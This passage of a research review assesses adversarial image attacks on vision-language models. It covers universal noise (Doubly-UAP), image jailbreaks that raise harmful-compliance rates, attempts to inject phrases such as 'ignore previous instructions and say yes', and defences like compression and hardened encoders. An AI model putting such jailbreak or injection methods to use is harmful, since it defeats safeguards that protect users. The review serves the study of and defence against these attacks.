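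On Mantis-Eval, a set of 217 multi-image questions, Doubly-UAP had a success rate of 56.9% on Mantis-CLIP and between 48.4% and 56.7% on the other models. LAMP reached 73.4% on Mantis-CLIP and between 73.2% and 84.6% on the others. At face value, Doubly-UAP is less effective than LAMP but still transfers well to unfamiliar models, including some with different encoders.

The success rates don't isolate the effect of the attacks, because they count every attacked question the model answers incorrectly, including those it would have got wrong anyway. The paper gives no error rates for clean images, but two patterns suggest that ordinary errors make up a large part of the totals. On Mantis-CLIP, the benchmarks with the highest and lowest rates are the same for every attack, as would happen if some benchmarks were simply harder. LAMP also has a higher success rate on Qwen-VL-Chat than on the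 model its noise was computed for, although such noise normally works best on its source model.

The numbers are not fully consistent either. Doubly-UAP's rate against Mantis-CLIP on Mantis-Eval is 56.87% in one table and 46.45% in another. Two different baselines have identical results on all five benchmarks for Mantis-CLIP. Removing the contagious term lowers LAMP's rate by about 3 points in one test and 12 in another. With only 217 questions, sampling error is about 7 points either way. The comparison is evidence that an attack built for several images does better on several images, but it is weak evidence of how well Doubly-UAP transfers.

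### Encoders the attacker does not have

Research on single-image noise gives a better idea of how hard it is to attack an unfamiliar encoder. Mei and colleagues computed noise on one encoder and tested it on VLMs with others, using the same budget as Doubly-UAP, 16/255. Alongside ordinary CLIP, they used two versions that other researchers had trained to resist adversarial noise, TeCoA and FARE. The CIDEr caption scores were:

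| Source of the noise | MiniGPT-4 | mPLUG-Owl2 | Qwen-VL |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 96.7 | 132.3 | 138.5 |
| Ordinary CLIP | 55.2 | 124.9 | 131.2 |
| TeCoA | 11.0 | 96.4 | 102.7 |
| FARE | 8.9 | 88.0 | 101.4 |

Noise from ordinary CLIP lowered MiniGPT-4's score considerably but the other two models' scores by only 5% to 6%. Noise from the hardened encoders worked much better on all three models. Mei and colleagues argue that this is because superficial noise is enough to fool ordinary CLIP, while a hardened encoder forces the optimiser to make larger changes to what the image appears to mean, which also affect other encoders.

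Transfer in the opposite direction failed almost completely. Noise computed on mPLUG-Owl2's encoder cut that model's caption score to 9.1 but left LLaVA-1.5's at 114.5, about its normal level. Mei and colleagues suggest that the encoders of large VLMs become specialised during training, and their plots show the vectors of three such encoders in separate clusters. If they are right, a universal pattern computed on CLIP may become less useful as developers train their encoders further. An attacker could try computing Doubly-UAP on a hardened encoder instead, but Mei and colleagues' results do not show whether the benefit would remain when one pattern has to work on every image.

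Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Grounding-Driven Attack*, divide the problem into two steps. The noise must disturb the target model's encoder as well as the one it was computed on, and that disturbance must then change the language model's answer. They argue that single-image attacks often fail because different models rely on different parts of the same picture.

To measure this, they took the 20% of patches that mattered most to each model and calculated the overlap, which is the number of patches in both sets divided by the number in either. The overlap was 0.156 between CLIP and SigLIP, another widely used encoder, and 0.112 between LLaVA and the large version of CLIP. Two random selections of 20% would overlap by about 0.111, so LLaVA and the large CLIP shared about as many important patches as would be expected by chance.

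A map of the regions most relevant to a caption of the image had a higher overlap with LLaVA, at 0.223. Zhang and colleagues therefore concentrate the noise on those regions, and report that their attack transfers better to both open and commercial VLMs than earlier encoder attacks do.

Their diagnosis applies only partly to Doubly-UAP. Its pattern makes the vectors of all patches alike, so it does not need to target the important regions, and a mismatch between those regions should matter less. The pattern still has to disturb the inner layers of an encoder it was not computed on, and the weak transfer from CLIP to mPLUG-Owl2 and Qwen-VL suggests this is harder.

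## What it shows about the safety of vision-language models

Doubly-UAP shows that faint noise can make a VLM interpret images unreliably. It gives no evidence that such noise makes a VLM carry out harmful requests, because Kim and colleagues did not test harmful requests or measure refusals in either version of the paper.

### Wrong answers and harmful compliance

A wrong answer does harm when somebody acts on it. A blind person may rely on a VLM to read a medicine label, and a software agent may use one to decide which button on a web page to click. The attack is untargeted, so the attacker can't choose which button the agent clicks, but can stop the agent from working or make it act on things that aren't there. Training a model to refuse harmful requests doesn't protect against this attack, because the user's request is harmless.

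Harmful compliance is a different failure, in which the model understands a request it should refuse and carries it out. Noise that turns answers into gibberish is of little use to someone who wants dangerous instructions, since they need a coherent reply. InstructBLIP stays coherent under attack, so the noise could in principle weaken its refusals too, but Kim and colleagues did not test this.

The scores also can't show whether the attack makes models comply with harmful requests. The instructions for the GPT-4o rating treat a refusal as a severe factual deviation, so a refusal under attack would count as a successful attack, whereas in a test of harmful compliance it would count as a failed one. Such a test would give a model the same harmful requests with clean and with perturbed images, and compare how often it complied. The clean images are needed because some VLMs comply with many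 harmful requests even without an attack.

Disrupting a VLM can also be useful. *Revisiting CroPA* suggests adding noise to personal photographs so that VLMs cannot extract private information from them. With a universal pattern, this would take little computation, but anyone who obtained the pattern could subtract most of it.

### Images that weaken refusals

The classic example of an image that does cause harmful compliance comes from Qi, Henderson and colleagues (2023), in *Visual Adversarial Examples Jailbreak Aligned Large Language Models*. They paired one image with 40 harmful instructions, sampled ten answers to each from MiniGPT-4, and checked by hand whether the model had complied. The compliance rates, in per cent, were:

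| Type of request | Ordinary image | Noise of 16/255 | Unlimited noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks on identity groups | 26.2 | 61.5 | 78.5 |
| Disinformation | 48.9 | 58.9 | 91.1 |
| Violence or crime | 50.1 | 80.0 | 84.0 |
| Hostility to humanity | 20.0 | 50.0 | 63.3 |

The attack in the middle column has the same budget as Doubly-UAP, so the two differ in their aim rather than in the strength of the noise. The effect also extended to disinformation and instructions for violence, which Qi and colleagues had not designed the image to elicit. But MiniGPT-4's refusals were weak to begin with, since it complied with half of the requests about violence or crime when given an ordinary image.

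A version of LLaVA built on Llama 2 Chat, a language model with more careful safety training, was also vulnerable. Qi and colleagues tested it on 1,225 openings chosen to provoke toxic text, and the attack raised the share of toxic continuations from 9.2% to 52.3%.

Some of this effect carried over to other models. The image made for MiniGPT-4 raised InstructBLIP's share of toxic continuations from 34.2% to 57.5%, and LLaVA's from 9.2% to 17.9%. The raised figures are the highest from several noise budgets, and getting a model to produce toxic text is easier than getting it to give a useful answer to a harmful request.

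In *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024) used a stricter test of success. They studied more than 40 open VLMs and had Claude 3 Opus score whether the answers were both harmful and useful to the person asking. Every image worked on the VLM it was made for but transferred little or not at all to others, even those with the same vision encoder or language model. Images made for eight VLMs at once worked on all eight but on none outside the group.

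Adversarial images transferred only between nearly identical models, and then only partly. When VLMs started from the same weights and differed only in some extra training data, the score on the new model rose from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, compared with 87.5% on the original. Further training also weakened the effect. An image made for a VLM after one pass through its training data scored about 40% after three passes, not far above the 30% without an attack.

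Images made for eight close relatives of a target model reached nearly the maximum score on the target, so jailbreaks can transfer. But an attacker will rarely have access to eight close relatives of a commercial model. Schaeffer and colleagues stress that they aren't ruling out transferable jailbreaks, and that a more sophisticated method might have given different results.

### Why disruption spreads more easily than control

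A shared encoder was enough for Doubly-UAP to work on several VLMs, but not for these jailbreak images. The aim of the attack probably matters more than which parts of the encoder it targets. Kim and colleagues say their noise transfers because it targets the encoder's most vulnerable components, but their own baselines suggest that this is at most part of the reason. The text baseline does not target the middle layers, yet it changed more than 90% of captions on both InstructBLIP and MiniGPT-4, which have different language models. (MiniGPT-4 changes 35.0% of its captions without any attack.)

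If two VLMs share an encoder and their adapters are single matrices, W₁ and W₂, then noise that changes the encoder's output by Δz changes their visual tokens by W₁Δz and W₂Δz. Large changes are usually enough to disrupt both models, and their direction hardly matters because almost any large change leads to a wrong answer. But to make the first model say something specific, W₁Δz has to be in a specific direction. W₂ will generally turn the same Δz in a different direction, and the second language model may need a different change anyway to say the same thing.

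Experiments by Schaeffer and colleagues fit this account. They tested two VLMs that began with identical weights. One trained its adapter and language model together from the start, while the other first trained its adapter alone. Attacks did not transfer between the two at all. They conclude that how visual information enters the language model is critical to transfer.

They also suggest that images give the optimiser too much freedom. A 20-token text attack has at most about 10^100 possible forms, whereas a 512 by 512 colour image has roughly 10^2,000,000. The optimiser can therefore probably always find an image that exploits the peculiarities of the specific models it is attacking. This would explain why attacking eight VLMs at once took no more steps than attacking one, and why the resulting image did not work on a ninth.

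### Attempts to choose the words

*VisInject* measures disruption and control on the same answers. Its authors, Pang Liu and Yingjie Lao of Tufts University, tried to make four small open VLMs say one of seven phrases, such as a web address or a request for a card number, in reply to harmless questions. The noise budget was 16/255. They compared 6,615 pairs of clean and attacked answers, first with a simple measure of text similarity and then with an AI judge, which also looked for any trace of the phrase. The results, in per cent, were:

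| Model | Text changed | Substantially different | Any trace of the phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 100.0 | 79.2 | 0.9 |
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 100.0 | 56.2 | 1.0 |
| DeepSeek-VL-1.3B | 98.6 | 63.0 | 1.6 |
| BLIP-2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| All pairs | 66.4 | 46.6 | 0.8 |

Only two answers, or 0.03%, contained the exact phrase. In both, Qwen2.5-VL printed the web address in response to a screenshot. Another 17 contained something similar, such as "account number" instead of "card number", and 31 were related only in theme. No answer showed any trace of the phrase "ignore previous instructions and say yes".

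The gap between disruption and control is large, but it is partly due to the method. Liu and Lao passed their signal through a ready-made noise generator that, as they acknowledge, tends to lose the exact wording. Attacks that adjust the noise directly for one image and one model do much better, and CroPA often produces its chosen word exactly. The experiment therefore shows that this attack disrupts far more than it controls, but it doesn't establish a limit on control in general. The models are also small, all under four billion parameters, and the AI judge's accuracy is uncertain. Liu and Lao checked the judge against another AI model, Claude Opus 4.7, which the paper describes as a "human labeller".

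The noise generator and the shrinking of the image from 448 to 224 pixels before BLIP-2 receives it are more likely causes of BLIP-2's complete immunity than any property of the model. Liu and Lao mention both as possibilities. *VisInject* also suggests that the Q-Former, which compresses the image into 32 vectors, may filter out the noise, and proposes this design as a possible defence. But InstructBLIP has a Q-Former too, and Doubly-UAP changed 94.1% of InstructBLIP's answers about the main object. CroPA also works well on BLIP-2 itself at the same budget.

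*Revisiting CroPA* comes closest to using Doubly-UAP's idea to control what a model outputs. Its value-vector loss raised the rate at which BLIP-2 printed the word "bomb" to 96.9%, with the largest gain on captions, from 69.6% to 98.1%. On OpenFlamingo, the rate rose from 82.3% to 92.7%. The paper presents this as evidence that the method bypasses safety mechanisms. That claim is too strong, because the study used ordinary questions about pictures and did not measure refusals.

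When the study turned to transfer between models, it gave up the chosen word and counted untargeted successes instead. The overall rates, in per cent, were:

| Noise made for | Tested on | CroPA | CroPA with value-vector loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2 | InstructBLIP | 50.7 | 68.5 |
| BLIP-2 | LLaVA | 30.4 | 53.3 |
| BLIP-2 | OpenFlamingo | 14.4 | 23.4 |
| InstructBLIP | BLIP-2 | 22.9 | 49.0 |
| InstructBLIP | LLaVA | 13.5 | 35.6 |
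| InstructBLIP | OpenFlamingo | 6.0 | 13.8 |
| OpenFlamingo | BLIP-2 | 3.4 | 10.1 |
| OpenFlamingo | InstructBLIP | 2.9 | 9.4 |
| OpenFlamingo | LLaVA | 3.7 | 10.3 |

The value-vector loss helped in every pairing. Noise transferred best from BLIP-2 to InstructBLIP, which share an encoder. But a shared encoder cannot fully explain the transfer, because noise from BLIP-2 worked better on LLaVA, which uses a different encoder, than noise from InstructBLIP did on BLIP-2.

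It is also unclear how the paper counts successful attacks. It defines success as a failure to give the correct output, but VLMs make errors on more than 3% or 4% of inputs without any attack, so the figures must leave out at least some ordinary errors. The comparison between columns is more reliable than the absolute rates.

The same study looked for a single pattern that works on all images, again without a chosen word. CroPA succeeded in 43.6% of cases, or 70.6% when the training images included blends of several photographs. This is closer to what Doubly-UAP does, but it also disrupts the model's output without controlling it.

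### Compression and purification

A cheap defence is to compress the image before the model sees it. JPEG compression divides an image into small blocks, describes each block as a mixture of coarse and fine patterns, and rounds off the fine ones most heavily. Adversarial noise often depends on fine patterns, so some of it disappears. Kim and colleagues tested a mild setting, quality 90 out of 100. The success rates in classification, in per cent, were:

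| Model | No attack | Doubly-UAP | Doubly-UAP after JPEG |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 9.4 | 96.1 | 49.3 |
| LLaVA | 22.1 | 97.5 | 63.5 |
| InstructBLIP | 3.5 | 94.1 | 71.3 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 42.5 | 89.9 | 80.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 20.4 | 96.4 | 88.5 |

Kim and colleagues emphasise that Doubly-UAP remains stronger than the baselines on every model after JPEG compression. But for LLaVA-1.5, the more important result is that such light compression removes about half the effect. The share of answers that best match the true label recovers from 1.0% to 13.6%, compared with 22.0% on clean images. For Qwen2.5-VL, this share recovers only from 1.4% to 4.5%, compared with 32.0% on clean images. The patterns for the two encoders look different, and perhaps Qwen2.5-VL's relies more on coarse structure, which JPEG preserves.

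Many websites compress uploaded pictures, so noise made for LLaVA-1.5 may lose much of its strength before it reaches a model. Stronger compression would probably remove more of the noise, but the picture would also lose some detail. But an attacker who expects compression could account for it when computing the noise. Kim and colleagues did not test stronger compression or noise designed to survive compression.

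A more thorough method is DiffPure, which adds random noise to the image and then uses an image-generating model to restore a clean picture. Qi and colleagues tested it against their jailbreak images on MiniGPT-4. For images with a budget of 64/255, DiffPure reduced the share of toxic continuations from 67.2% to between 30% and 39%, depending on the setting, close to the 34.8% for an ordinary image. For images with a budget of 16/255, it reduced the share from 53.6% to between 38% and 50%, so the fainter noise was harder to remove.

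These results don't directly apply to Doubly-UAP. Qi and colleagues measured toxic text, and a purified image can pass that test even if it has lost the small print on a label. A defence against wrong answers has to remove the noise but keep the details the user is asking about.

### Hardened encoders

Compression and purification clean up the image, while adversarial training makes the encoder more robust by training it on perturbed images. Qi and colleagues thought this required too much computation for systems as large as language models, but a VLM's developers can train only the encoder this way, and it is much smaller than the language model.

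TeCoA and FARE, the hardened versions of CLIP that Mei and colleagues used in their transfer tests, both take this approach. TeCoA trains the encoder to match perturbed images with their correct labels. FARE, which Christian Schlarmann and colleagues introduced in *Robust CLIP* (2024), needs no labels. It starts from the original encoder φ₀ and trains a copy φ to solve

$$\min_{\phi}\;\mathbb{E}_x\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\bigl\|\phi(x+\delta)-\phi_0(x)\bigr\|^2\right]$$

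At each step, the inner part finds the noise that does the most damage to an image, and the outer part adjusts the encoder so that its output for the noisy image stays close to the original encoder's output for the clean image. Because its outputs stay close to CLIP's, the hardened encoder can replace CLIP in an existing VLM without retraining the language model. It loses some accuracy on ordinary images because it also becomes less sensitive to fine detail that is sometimes informative.

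Kim and colleagues did not test Doubly-UAP on a hardened encoder, so its effect on one is unknown. Schlarmann and colleagues trained their hardened FARE encoders against budgets of 2/255 and 4/255, well below Doubly-UAP's 16/255. But a universal pattern is usually weaker than noise made for one image, so a hardened encoder may withstand it at a larger budget than the one used in training. The experiment would be easy to run because the attack needs only the encoder.

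Standard adversarial training of this kind protects the encoder's final output. Kim and colleagues suggest that defenders may need to reinforce the middle-layer value vectors directly. One way would be to add a term for those vectors to the training objective, but they did not try it.

### One encoder in many products

A single pattern may be enough to disrupt every product that contains the same public encoder. Developers have to filter the images or change the encoder, because more safety training for the language model cannot fix this. They also need a new adapter if the changed encoder produces different vectors.

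Training a new encoder does not protect a model from this attack if the encoder's weights are public. The developers of Qwen2.5-VL trained their encoder from scratch but published its weights, so Kim and colleagues could compute a pattern for it, as they had for CLIP.

For closed models, the risk depends on whether the noise transfers to an unknown encoder, and there is almost no evidence about this for universal noise of this kind. *VisInject* reports that Liu and Lao uploaded one of their two successful images to GPT-4o by hand. The model noticed distortion, read the code in the image correctly and did not print the web address. This was a single trial of a different attack on a model that is now old, and they did not keep the transcript. Zhang and colleagues' single-image attack did transfer to commercial VLMs, so closed models are not immune to adversarial noise, but none of these studies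 tested Doubly-UAP on a closed model.
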